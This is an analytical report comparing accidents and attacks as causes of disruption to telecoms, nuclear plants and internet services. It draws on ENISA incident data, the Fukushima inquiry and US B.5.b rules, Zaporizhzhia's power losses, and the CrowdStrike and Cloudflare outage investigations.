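One year's losses don't reliably predict the next year's. Natural events caused the loss of 72 million user hours in 2023 and 605 million in 2024, when eight incidents involving floods accounted for 318 million. Losses from system failures fell from 3,439 million hours to 548 million. Total losses fell by more than half, which Naydenov and colleagues suggest may mean that networks are becoming more resilient. But faulty software changes accounted for 2,731 million lost hours in 2023. Without them, losses rose slightly,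 from about 1,175 million hours to about 1,220 million, so the improvement may just mean that no update went as badly wrong in 2024 as in 2023.

The mix of causes has been steadier than the losses. System failures caused 65% of the 1,930 telecoms incidents between 2012 and 2024, human error 20%, natural events 10% and malicious actions 6%. Nearly half the malicious incidents were denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a service with traffic until it stops responding. Countries mostly lowered their reporting thresholds over the period, so the rise in reports does not show that outages became more common.

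### All sectors since 2020

Telecoms companies are more exposed to weather and diggers than most organisations because their cables run across whole countries. ENISA also keeps a public database of incidents in all the sectors that have to report, including health, energy, transport and banking. The table uses the version of 18 June 2026, with user hours in millions.

| Year | System failures (incidents) | Malicious actions (incidents) | Hours lost to system failures | Hours lost to human error | Hours lost to external events | Hours lost to malicious actions |
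|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 238 | 134 | 785 | 383 | 59 | 89 |
| 2021 | 281 | 164 | 904 | 4,677 | 41 | 3,103 |
| 2022 | 645 | 256 | 11,419 | 681 | 172 | 12,966 |
| 2023 | 625 | 457 | 3,492 | 229 | 75 | 3,397 |
| 2024 | 753 | 466 | 619 | 407 | 605 | 805 |
| 2025 | 447 | 941 | 187 | 5 | 15 | 22 |

In 2025, malicious incidents outnumbered system failures by more than two to one, the first time they had been more common. But system failures caused more than eight times as many lost user hours, and the average system failure caused about 18 times as many as the average malicious incident.

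In 2021, 2022 and 2024, by contrast, malicious actions caused more lost hours than system failures, even though there were fewer of them each year. But system failures are only one kind of accident, and in 2021 human error caused more lost hours than either malicious actions or system failures. If system failures, human error and external events such as storms all count as accidents, malicious actions caused more lost hours than accidents only in 2022, by about 6%.

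A single incident probably determined the 2022 result. The database lists 20 incidents in public administration that year, which affected 6.2 million users, lasted 2,094 hours in total and caused 12.0 billion lost user hours. The average loss was 1,938 hours per user, so at least one incident must have lasted that long, or about 81 days. The other 19 together lasted less than 160 hours. Even if all 6.2 million users had been cut off for all of that time, they would have lost under a billion user hours, so one incident must account for at least 11 billion.

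It was almost certainly an attack. The 2022 totals for human error and external events are far too small to contain it, which leaves system failures and malicious actions. If it had been a system failure, the remaining system failures that year, which affected more than 2.5 billion users, would have cost them less than ten minutes each on average. That is implausibly short for outages serious enough to report. (The number of users is several times the population of the EU because the same person counts again in each incident, and some reports probably include users elsewhere.)

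From 2020 to 2024, attacks caused 20.4 billion of the 44.9 billion user hours lost, or 45%. Without the one incident in 2022, their share would be roughly a quarter. That incident belongs in any estimate of total harm, since much security spending aims to prevent rare, very large attacks. But because the share depends largely on one event, attacks would look much less important in a similar period without such an event.

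Losses from accidents can be just as concentrated. In the first three months of 2026, system failures caused 806 million lost user hours, more than four times their total for all of 2025, while malicious actions caused 0.7 million. Nearly all the hours lost to system failures came from 53 incidents involving software compatibility or configuration, and nearly all of those hours were lost in banking.

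### Whether attacks overtook failures in 2025

Otmar Lendl of CERT.at argued in February 2026 that ENISA had published the 2025 reversal without the information needed to interpret it. He compared it to hospital statistics in which accidents had caused most emergency treatment for years and then deliberate violence suddenly caused half. In his view, nobody could present such figures to the press without explaining whether violence had increased or the hospitals had started counting differently.

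Lendl thinks NIS2 is probably part of the explanation but could not confirm this from the published data. Countries brought the law into force at different times, so any jump in reports is spread over more than two years of EU totals. Lendl suggested plotting each country's reports by months since its own law took effect, which would show any jump clearly.

Voluntary reports are another possible cause. In Austria, they concern malicious activity much more often than mandatory reports do, so if a new system brings in more of them, the malicious share rises even if nothing has changed on the networks. Countries also differ in how they collect reports. Lendl had heard that one mid-sized country received fewer reports than Austria, and pointed out that a small country with very low reporting thresholds could send more reports than some larger ones.

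Other totals in ENISA's database support the idea that the change in rules mattered. Reports from public administration, which the previous EU directive did not cover, rose from 60 in 2024 to 531 in 2025. That increase of 471 nearly matches the increase of 475 in malicious incidents, although the totals do not show whether these are largely the same incidents. The category for unknown causes had no entries before 2025 and 473 that year, which may explain some of the fall in system failures.

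Telecoms outages may also have dropped out of the data when NIS2 replaced the separate telecoms reporting law. In digital infrastructure, the sector that includes telecoms, the hours lost fell from 2.4 billion in 2024 to 0.13 billion in 2025, and Europe's networks are unlikely to have become almost twenty times more reliable in a year. The number of incidents with a large or very large impact was 246 in both years, so the extra reports in 2025 do not seem to reflect more big disruptions. This comparison is rough because 610 of the 2025 incidents have no proper impact rating.

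Voluntary reports are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The database separates "significant" incidents, which organisations must report under NIS2, from lesser ones. All 543 incidents recorded for the second quarter of 2026, up to mid-June, are labelled significant, and 346 (64%) were malicious. But all these entries also show zero users and zero hours, so they seem incomplete, and the label may be unreliable too.

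Some other entries are plainly wrong. The database lists a combined length of 12 million hours, or about 1,370 years, for the 185 incidents of 2019. For 2025, it lists 494 incidents under natural disasters but only 82 under external events, the category that includes natural disasters.

Lendl concluded that the figures were not "fit for decision making". That is fair for the 2025 reversal, which is weak evidence that attacks have become more common than failures. The longer record is somewhat more reliable, at least for telecoms, where the mix of causes has been similar for 13 years. Reports of malicious incidents were already rising before 2025, from 134 in 2020 to 457 in 2023, so some of the increase is probably real.

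### A list that contains only attacks

ENISA also publishes a yearly *Threat Landscape*, which is probably better known than the outage figures. The 2025 edition analyses nearly 4,900 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Many Attacks Aimed at EU Targeted OT, Says Cybersecurity Agency*, the incidents came from public reports, EU countries and members of an information-sharing programme. CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe* adds that 77% were denial-of-service attacks, but that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, did the most damage.

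The *Threat Landscape* covers attacks and threats, so it leaves out faulty updates, however many people they affect. It helps security teams decide which attacks to prepare for, but it cannot show what share of disruption attackers cause. An official who read only this report would learn of thousands of attacks and no accidents, whereas the same agency's telecoms report for 2024 lists 173 accidents and 15 attacks.

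Incident counts are also a poor guide to harm. About 3,800 of the 4,900 incidents were denial-of-service attacks, but another type of incident did the most damage. By contrast, in the all-sector database for 2025, denial-of-service attacks featured in incidents that accounted for 17 million of the 22 million user hours lost to malicious actions, while 68 ransomware incidents accounted for only 0.17 million. These two rankings of harm cannot both be good, and the low figure for ransomware is probably due to the limits of user hours as a measure of its harm.

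### What operators report

The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and assesses data centres, surveys operators about outages independently of these government systems. Half of the operators in its 2025 survey had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020 (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026, *Annual outage analysis 2026*).

Power failures were the main cause of 45% of the most recent outages that had an impact, compared with 54% a year earlier. Only 96 operators answered in 2025, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the fall may be due to chance. In a separate survey of IT services in early 2026, network problems were the most common cause, followed by power. The published answers to that question have no separate category for attacks, so some attacks may be counted as network or software problems.

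The survey and the telecoms data also treat human error differently. ENISA lists it as a root cause, and it accounted for 19% of telecoms incidents in 2024. Donnellan and colleagues treat it as a contributor to outages with other causes, because a generator that fails to start may have been poorly maintained. Of the operators they surveyed, 92% said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages. The two figures are compatible, but someone arguing for more staff training could make the problem look four or five times as large by citing the second.

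In Uptime's survey, 87% of 98 operators with a recent outage said that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it. There is little other evidence on how much harm extra effort against accidents might prevent. This evidence is weak, since people often overestimate afterwards how easily they could have avoided a problem, and Uptime sells services meant to prevent outages. It also leaves out the cost of better management. Still, the answers have some credibility because most operators blamed themselves, which they had little incentive to do.

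Uptime also collects outages from news reports and other public sources. Of the ten major outages it lists for 2025, three were ransomware attacks and seven were apparently accidents, such as configuration errors, fires and a cooling failure. Damage to fibre and other cables was the leading cause among the 122 outages it tracked that year. Cable damage can result from sabotage, theft, accidents or weather, and the cause is often hard to establish. Uptime warns that public reports over-represent large, consumer-facing services. It also generally leaves out security breaches unless they can stop a service completely, so its figures have the same gap as ENISA's.

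### What user hours leave out

User hours measure interruption, but many attackers avoid interrupting anything. A thief copying a customer database or a spy reading a ministry's email is less likely to be noticed if everything keeps running. User hours therefore probably undercount harm from attacks more than harm from accidents.

The database counts user hours only when a service goes down, so somebody who lost their savings to fraud without an outage would add nothing to the total. In 2025, organisations reported 20 incidents in which somebody had taken trade secrets or other sensitive information. These affected about 34,000 users but added no user hours. Another 32 incidents involved fraud and added about 16,000 user hours in all, equivalent to 16,000 people losing service for one hour.

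Even attacks that stop work can add little to the total user time lost. The 68 ransomware incidents together caused less lost user time than one outage that cuts off 100,000 people for two hours. Ransomware often hits a company's factories, warehouses or offices, where few people count as "users" of a service. According to Donnellan and colleagues, an attack in 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar for five weeks, with estimated losses of £1.9 billion.

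The comparison with outages depends on what an hour of service is worth. If losing an hour of phone or internet service cost a person £1 on average (an invented figure), the 1,743 million user hours lost in EU telecoms in 2024 would have cost £1.7 billion, slightly less than the Jaguar attack alone. At £10 an hour, the outages would have cost about nine times as much as the attack, and at 10p less than a tenth as much. Accidents could therefore rank above or below attacks by money, even where the ranking by time is clear.

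The harm from espionage is even harder to value. CERT-EU, which helps protect the EU's own institutions from cyberattacks, found that spying and "prepositioning" accounted for 38% of the malicious activity it recorded in 2025, more than any other motive. Prepositioning means gaining hidden access to a network to use later, perhaps in a conflict. Crime accounted for another 30%. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* identified at least 174 groups behind the activity, up from 110 the year before, although better detection could explain part of that rise. Most of the harm from prepositioning would come later, if at all, so counts of past disruption cannot include it.

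Counts of user hours also leave out some of the harm from accidents. A battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in 2025 disrupted hundreds of systems and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Another fire that year, which investigators suspect started with an electrical fault, damaged a telephone exchange in Cairo and killed people. The count would include the disruption from both fires but not the lost data or the deaths.

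## Investigations of nuclear events where safety and security met

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 is especially useful for comparing safety with security. American nuclear plants had by then spent years preparing for a similar loss of power and cooling because their regulator was worried about terrorists.

### An order written with terrorists in mind

Section B.5.b of the security orders that the NRC issued after 11 September 2001 required each plant to plan how it would keep its nuclear fuel cool after a large explosion or fire destroyed a big part of the site. Such an event could cut off electricity, disable the control room and block the usual routes around the plant all at once.

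The NRC kept the details from the public. An archived news report, *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*, describes the 2006 guidance. Plants had to keep portable batteries and containers of compressed air, write procedures for operating vent valves and cooling systems by hand, and train their operators to follow them. These measures don't depend on what caused the damage. If a battery stays dry, it can power a gauge after a flood as well as after a bomb.

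Staff from Japan's regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), visited the NRC in 2006 and 2008 for briefings on B.5.b, but NISA did not tell Japan's plant operators what it had learned. According to The Japan Times' *NRC briefed NISA on contingencies Tepco in dark* (2012), a NISA official said that the Americans had barred the visitors from taking notes or discussing the briefings with outsiders, including the power companies. If so, secrecy about security helped keep a useful safety measure out of Japan. But the official had a reason to spread the blame, and NISA could have told plants to buy batteries and train their staff without repeating anything the Americans had said.

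### How the Fukushima accident unfolded

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its fuel remains radioactive. Water must carry that heat away, and most of the pumps, valves and gauges involved need electricity.

*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) is the fullest official account of how Fukushima lost its electricity. The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Three of the plant's six reactors were running, and they shut down automatically. Several power lines connected the plant to the grid, but they came from only two substations, and the earthquake put both out of action. A backup line from another company could not supply Unit 1 because the sockets did not match. The emergency diesel generators then started as designed.

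The tsunami peaked at 15:37. The flood wrecked the diesel generators, seawater cooling pumps and wiring, and Units 1, 2 and 4 lost battery power. Unit 3 had battery power until the early hours of 13 March. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived, and Units 5 and 6 shut down safely. The generators and the switchgear that distributed their power stood in or near the same buildings, so one flood disabled nearly all of them.

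Operators at the damaged reactors now had no lights, gauges or controls. Some cooling systems ran on the reactors' own steam, but they eventually stopped too. Staff then had to lower the pressure inside each reactor so that fire engines could pump water in, and open vents to protect the containment vessel. They did this by torchlight amid debris, aftershocks and rising radiation, using a manual with missing diagrams. The overheated fuel produced hydrogen, which exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4.

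Core damage began at very different times in the reactors. The table gives estimates from the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

| Reactor | Core damage began | Time since the tsunami | Emergency water injection began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 11 March, 18:50 | About 3 hours | 12 March, 05:46 |
| Unit 3 | 13 March, 10:40 | About 43 hours | 13 March, 09:25 |
| Unit 2 | 14 March, 19:20 | About 76 hours | 14 March, 19:54 |

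### What the Japanese commission found

The commission on the Fukushima accident, which the Japanese parliament had given the power to demand documents, interviewed 1,167 people. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. NISA, one of the regulators, and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity, but neither had acted on it. NISA told operators that they need not plan for a total blackout because the probability was small, and then asked them to write the justification.

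Operators also chose their own measures against severe accidents, which covered internal causes such as human error but not earthquakes or tsunamis, even though Japan has many of both. TEPCO lobbied against new rules because it feared they would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. It used risk estimates selectively, citing a low calculated probability of a large tsunami as a reason to do nothing while also arguing that such calculations were too uncertain to act on.

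NISA had neglected both accidents and attacks, which the commission attributed to the regulator having come to serve the industry it supervised. The commission did not suggest that work on attacks had distracted NISA from accidents, so Fukushima is poor evidence that attention to one crowds out attention to the other. If anything, it suggests that more attention to attacks would have made the plant safer.

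### Whether the security measures would have helped

The commission wrote that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had passed on the B.5.b measures and TEPCO had adopted them. Given TEPCO's record of resisting new rules, it is doubtful that the company would have adopted them unless NISA had made them compulsory. The commission also concluded that nobody could have changed the course of events once all power was gone, given how poorly the staff were trained and equipped. Both statements can be true, since B.5.b was meant to correct those failings in training and equipment.

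The case for the measures is strongest at Units 2 and 3, where workers had between two and three days before the cores began to fail. That was probably long enough for trained staff with portable batteries and compressed air to open valves, lower the pressure and start pumping water earlier than they did. Saving Unit 3 would probably also have prevented the explosion at Unit 4, because the hydrogen that exploded had leaked from Unit 3.

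At Unit 1 the staff had about three hours. The reactor had an emergency cooling system called an isolation condenser, but TEPCO had no manual or training for using it in these conditions, and the staff were slow to confirm whether it was working. Procedures for running it by hand might have given the staff more time. But the commission thought the earthquake might have caused a small leak of cooling water, which TEPCO disputed. If there was a leak, batteries alone would not have been enough. Nobody could settle the question in 2012 because the equipment was out of reach inside the containment vessel.

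The claim also assumes that the security equipment would have been there and in working order. American inspections that spring give some reason for doubt. On 23 March 2011 the NRC told its inspectors to check how well every operating plant could cope with extreme events, including those for which the B.5.b equipment was intended. The NRC's *Summary of Observations Temporary Instruction 2515/183* reports that some equipment, mainly pumps, would not run when tested, and some was missing or in use for other work. At some plants, later building changes had made the plans unworkable, and fuel for the pumps was not always at hand. Some of the emergency equipment was in places that could flood or that were not qualified to withstand an earthquake.

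Where a plant stores its backup equipment matters, since the tsunami at Fukushima washed away vehicles, heavy machinery and oil tanks. A plant that prepared for an explosion could sensibly have kept its spare pump in a shed by the sea, and would have lost it in the tsunami.

The NRC and ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, counted the problems at American plants differently. In May 2011 the NRC announced that 12 of the 65 sites had issues with one or more requirements, nine of them over details of their B.5.b plans, and that none of these issues undermined a plant's ability to respond. ProPublica went through the inspection reports and found deficiencies at 60 sites, according to a summary of its *Nuke Plant Inspections Find Flaws in Disaster Readiness*, but it included smaller faults such as blocked drains and a lack of preventive maintenance. It agreed that the faults posed no immediate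 risk and were fairly easy to fix. The NRC also pointed out that plants had several backup plans, so the failure of one pump would not have left them unable to respond, but it acknowledged a possible industry-wide trend of failing to maintain emergency equipment.

The number of damaged reactors at Fukushima is another complication. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) found that the crews of different units competed for equipment and the emergency centre's attention. A single set of portable pumps and batteries would have had to serve three failing reactors.

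The B.5.b measures would probably have reduced the damage at Units 2 and 3 if the plant had maintained the equipment and kept it clear of the water. Their effect at Unit 1 is much less certain. These are untestable judgements about one plant, made with hindsight. The commission knew which precaution had been missed, whereas in 2008 B.5.b was one of many foreign practices that NISA could have copied. One accident also cannot show how often security equipment prevents others, because a plant saved by a spare battery would rarely get an inquiry.

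Neglect of rarely used emergency equipment is unlikely to be a uniquely Japanese problem, although the commission's chairman blamed ingrained habits of Japanese culture, such as reluctance to question authority. The American inspections found that some plants had let the equipment decay even under a different regulator and a compulsory rule.

### The American rules on portable equipment

Before 2011, American nuclear plants had stronger duties to prepare for losing large areas of the plant than for some of the worst accidents. The NRC's *Summary of Observations Temporary Instruction 2515/184* covers the guidelines operators would follow in a severe accident. The industry had introduced these guidelines voluntarily in the 1990s, and the NRC did not routinely oversee them. Similar voluntary arrangements had failed in Japan.

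Describing a problem as a security matter could speed up action on it, but not always enough. Some American reactors have relatively weak containment buildings and rely on electrically powered igniters to burn off hydrogen before it can build up and explode. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Document Details the Secret History of Nuclear Industry Stonewalling After 9/11*, the NRC decided in 2006 to "promptly require" extra power supplies for the igniters, apparently because the weakness affected security as well as safety. The industry's lobby group objected and asked for a private meeting with the commissioners. The Union of Concerned Scientists infers that the lobbying succeeded but does not know whether the meeting took place.

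After Fukushima the NRC applied the idea behind B.5.b to natural disasters. In March 2012 it ordered every plant to be able to keep its fuel cool through a long loss of power after an extreme natural event. Plants would rely first on installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally on supplies from elsewhere. They had to protect the portable equipment against floods and earthquakes, which addressed one of the weaknesses inspectors had found in 2011. In 2019 the NRC turned the order into a general rule, 10 CFR 50.155, and moved the B.5.b requirements into it. The rule covers both accidents and attacks because a plant needs much the same water, power and trained staff after either.

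Diplomats found it harder to combine safety and security. South Korea was due to host a summit on nuclear security in March 2012, following one that President Obama held in Washington in 2010. Dover and Pomper report in *Nuclear Security, Post-Fukushima* that after the accident, many Korean experts thought their public cared more about safety, while the Obama administration insisted on keeping the summit to security. The two governments compromised by adding topics where safety and security overlapped. Dover and Pomper supported this, noting that an attack "could mimic an accident in its effects", but warned against diluting the effort to secure nuclear material. The disagreement over the agenda is direct evidence that accidents and attacks can compete for political attention, even where the same equipment protects against both.

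### The break-in at Y-12

Security equipment can decay for the same reasons as safety equipment. Y-12, in Tennessee, is one of the main American stores of highly enriched uranium. In July 2012 three peace activists cut through its fences at night and reached the outside of the building that holds the uranium. They had come to protest and could not have removed the uranium, but the guards were slow to notice them.

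The sensors detected the activists, but the site's alarm system produced so many false alarms that guards had come to treat them as routine, and a broken camera prevented them from checking the spot from their control room. Animals, weather and faulty sensors can all set off an alarm, and a camera is the quickest way to rule them out. Without one, somebody has to drive out and check, so it is tempting to assume that the alarm is false.

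Frequent false alarms make slow responses hard to avoid. As an invented example, a site with 50 false alarms a day and one real intruder every ten years would have about 180,000 false alarms for each intruder. Almost any guard there would stop rushing to respond, however well the site had trained them and however realistic its exercises were.

The camera and alarm problems at Y-12 came from maintenance backlogs and a badly tuned alarm system, not from sabotage or deception by an attacker. Safety engineers deal with the same kinds of problems, such as a fire alarm that a plant's staff no longer believe. This one case doesn't show that most security failures have ordinary causes, and a stronger attacker could still defeat a site with perfect cameras. But the case does show that spending on guards and guns can achieve little if a site doesn't also pay for repairs.

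### Fighting that cuts a plant's power

Since 2022, armed forces have caused working nuclear sites to lose power, as Fukushima did at the start of its accident. Russian troops took control of the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine in March 2022, and it now lies close to the front line. All six reactors are in cold shutdown, so their fuel gives off much less heat than Fukushima's did just after the earthquake, but the reactors and the spent fuel pools still need cooling.

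On 25 November 2026 the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant lost all external power for the 28th time in the war, reportedly because of military activity. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that four of the plant's 19 emergency diesel generators started automatically, and that staff later shut down two to save fuel. Staff also turned off the heating and the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, and kept only some of the spent fuel cooling running. Temperatures rose but stayed within limits, and staff would have to restart the pumps from time to time to keep them there.

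These losses have become more frequent. The plant had its 17th around the start of June 2026, more than four years into the war, and its next 11 in less than six months. Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026) reports that the main 750-kilovolt line had been out of service since 24 March, leaving the plant with one smaller line. Safety engineers would expect such an increase after the loss of a backup, although heavier fighting near the remaining line could also explain it.

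Engineers' methods for analyzing accidents can also show how much attacks on power lines raise a risk calculated for peacetime. The invented plant discussed earlier, with two generators and a grid failure every twenty years, would lose all power about once in 8,600 years. Zaporizhzhia has lost its external power about six times a year since the war began. At that rate, the invented plant would lose all power about once in 70 years. Zaporizhzhia has far more than two generators, so its own risk from generators failing to start is much lower.

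The example also leaves out fuel, which all the generators at a site need. Zaporizhzhia's nineteen generators give little protection if shelling closes the roads to fuel trucks. Military activity stopped a diesel delivery planned for May, and an outage that began on 20 August lasted 18 days. On 1 September, World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026) quoted the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as warning that the plant could lose all power within about ten days unless it regained a line or received more diesel.

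The IAEA persuaded Russia and Ukraine to stop fighting locally, which armed guards could not have done, so that technicians could clear mines and repair the power line. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) describes the seventh such ceasefire. The ninth began on 5 December, after the plant had run on diesel for ten days. The plant's Russian-controlled management said that external power returned that evening, according to New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026).

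It is often unclear whether the people who cut these lines meant to endanger the plant, whose staff need diesel either way. Soldiers may be aiming at each other, the electricity grid or the plant itself, and IAEA statements usually refer only to "military activity". This makes the events hard to classify, much like the theft at Goiânia, where the men acted deliberately but did not intend the radiation exposure.

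The attack on the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates was more clearly deliberate. On 17 May 2026 a drone carrying explosives set fire to an electrical generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, and Unit 3 had to rely on its emergency diesel generators. The UAE's armed forces had intercepted two other drones. Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal. SpaceWar's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"* reports that the UAE blamed pro-Iran militants in Iraq.

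The equipment that kept Unit 3 safe was installed for storms and grid faults, and the staff had trained for emergencies of any kind. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) describes an IAEA team's visit in October at the UAE's request. The team praised the quick restoration of external power and recommended better coordination between safety and security. It focused on the plant's response and the country's emergency arrangements, so its praise is weak evidence of how well the UAE had protected the plant from drones. The IAEA had also trained the staff it praised (IAEA, 2026).

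Grossi does not think these attacks call for a big overhaul of safety standards. World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026) reports that he does expect a closer look at how external power lines reach nuclear plants, because designers did not always allow for frequent losses of external power. Separate routes for those lines would also help against storms and earthquakes, as they would have at Fukushima, where every line depended on the same two substations.

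A military strike can also have effects unlike those of an accident. In June 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency had been unable to check 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium since attacks on the country's nuclear facilities a year earlier. That is more than fifty times the total in the confirmed cases of theft and loss that the IAEA listed for 1993 to 2007. Nothing indicates that anyone has stolen it, but inspectors no longer know where it all is. The backup generators that can keep a reactor cool after a strike do not help inspectors account for uranium.

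## Investigations of software failures and cyberattacks

Equipment that American nuclear plants had bought in case of terrorist attacks might have limited the accident at Fukushima, but in computing, measures against attackers have sometimes caused accidents. The best evidence comes from companies' published investigations of their own failures. Companies have reasons to leave things out, but these reports often include code and minute-by-minute timelines, so outside engineers can check much of the content.

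### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early when the machine boots. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this lets Falcon see and block malicious software that also starts early. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

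CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. New versions of the program go through long tests, including a Microsoft certification programme. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files that describe attackers' behaviour, which Falcon reads without any change to its code. This gets protection to customers quickly, but the certification covers only the files that exist when a version is tested.

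In February 2024 CrowdStrike gave its Falcon security software a way to detect attacks that abuse "named pipes", which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of the new detection listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule CrowdStrike wrote accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never read it. On 19 July the company sent out two new rules, one of which required a particular value in that field. When Falcon tried to check it, the software read memory beyond the end of the 20-item list and crashed Windows.

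Several checks could have stopped this.

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Building the program | Nothing compared the number of fields in the definition with the number the code supplied |
| Twelve automated test cases | All of them accepted any value in the 21st field |
| Stress test of the new detection | It used a rule that matched any value |
| Automatic validation of each new file | The validator assumed that Falcon would supply 21 inputs |
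| Falcon itself, while running | It did not check whether the list was long enough |
| Release to customers | CrowdStrike did not send the file to a small group first |

The tests and the validator all relied on the assumption that the 21st input existed or did not matter, so they were not independent layers of defence in depth. A flood can disable two backup generators at once in the same way. A staged release would have limited the damage without anyone having to guess the mistake in advance. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 computers would have failed.

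CrowdStrike's update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many of them ran important services. Communications of the ACM reports that Sky News went off the air and that US Social Security offices closed for a day. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's Falcon software were back online.

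CrowdStrike does not appear to have been rushing on 19 July. The detection was already five months old, and nothing in the company's analysis suggests that the two rules were a response to an emergency. They went out quickly because the delivery system was built to handle every such file as urgent. Delaying them for a few hours would probably have reduced customers' protection very little.

CrowdStrike investigated the failure itself and hired two outside software security firms to review the code and the release process. It added the missing length check on 25 July and a check on the number of fields two days later. It introduced staged releases and let customers choose when and where to install the files. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) states that an attacker could not have exploited the bug, and a third-party review supported this conclusion.

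CrowdStrike's analysis covers the code thoroughly but gives little attention to management. It recommends staged releases in a single sentence, without explaining why the company had not been using them for these files. Outside investigators would probably have asked about that first. The US Cyber Safety Review Board did not take up the case, and the changes CrowdStrike lists are to its own procedures and do not bind its competitors.

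### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out hostile traffic. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model uses a file that lists the "features", or traits, that determine the score. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because people who run malicious bots change their tactics quickly.

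On 18 November 2025 engineers changed the permissions on a database, as part of work to make its queries more secure and reliable. Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that the query that built the features file then began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software reading the file could accept no more than 200. The new file exceeded the limit, the software failed, and people trying to reach Cloudflare's customers saw error pages. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, which would not take 60 features past 200, so this part of its explanation seems incomplete.)

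Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019.

The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. To inspect more of each incoming request, engineers began gradually raising a size limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. They then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off, using a system that changes settings across the whole network within seconds. This triggered a coding error that nobody had noticed for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, according to the report Cloudflare (2025) published that day.

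The engineers were careful with the step that looked risky and much less careful with the one that looked harmless. That is easy to do under time pressure, which in this case came from attackers. In Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks after the outage, the company wrote that it "needed to get ahead of the attackers" who wanted to exploit the React flaw. The November outage is weaker evidence about haste, since the database work was not urgent. Both outages involved a route for sending changes everywhere at once.

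Cloudflare built that route for speed but later concluded that near-instant changes were "rarely necessary". If that is right, the company had been accepting a large risk of accidents in return for a small gain in security. Other companies may face a harder choice, but both Cloudflare and CrowdStrike decided after an accident that they could release changes more slowly. Cloudflare began making this change after the November outage and had not finished when the December one happened.

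Cloudflare completed the plan in spring 2026. A new system now releases most internal configuration changes in stages, monitors for errors and reverses a change that causes them. Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. The company also wrote mandatory engineering rules, which it enforces with AI code reviews. One rule bans the shortcut that made its software crash on the oversized file. Rules like this mostly prevent the same mistake from recurring, so the staged releases probably matter more.

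### Security controls that slowed the repairs

Both Cloudflare outages lasted longer than necessary because security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. The company protects its internal tools with its own products, so when the network failed, some of the ways into those tools failed too. In November, customers who were not already logged in also could not change their settings, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel depends on a Cloudflare service that checks for bots, and that service was down.

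Access controls that stop intruders can also delay repairs, much as a security barrier at a nuclear plant can delay the fire crew. To address this, Cloudflare created backup ways of authorising staff for 18 key services and practised using them, including in a drill with more than 200 people in April 2026. Previously only a handful of people could use the emergency routes. Widening access should speed up repairs, but it also gives an intruder more accounts worth stealing, and Cloudflare has not published an estimate of that added risk.

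Engineers also have to decide what a security check should do when it breaks. If it "fails open", traffic passes unchecked, and if it "fails closed", traffic stops. Failing open is better in an accident and worse in an attack, particularly if the attacker can break the check on purpose. In November, Cloudflare's newer software effectively failed closed. Its systems now, where possible, fall back on the last configuration that worked. Otherwise, they fail open or closed depending on what its engineers chose for each case. The engineers chose open for bot detection, which seems reasonable, since a few hours of unwanted bots would harm most websites less than a few hours offline.

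### When a fault looks like an attack

For part of the November 2025 outage, Cloudflare's staff thought they were under attack. The network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because the database change had reached only some machines, so every five minutes the system could produce either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence. Staff also wondered whether the outage was part of a recent series of very large denial-of-service attacks.

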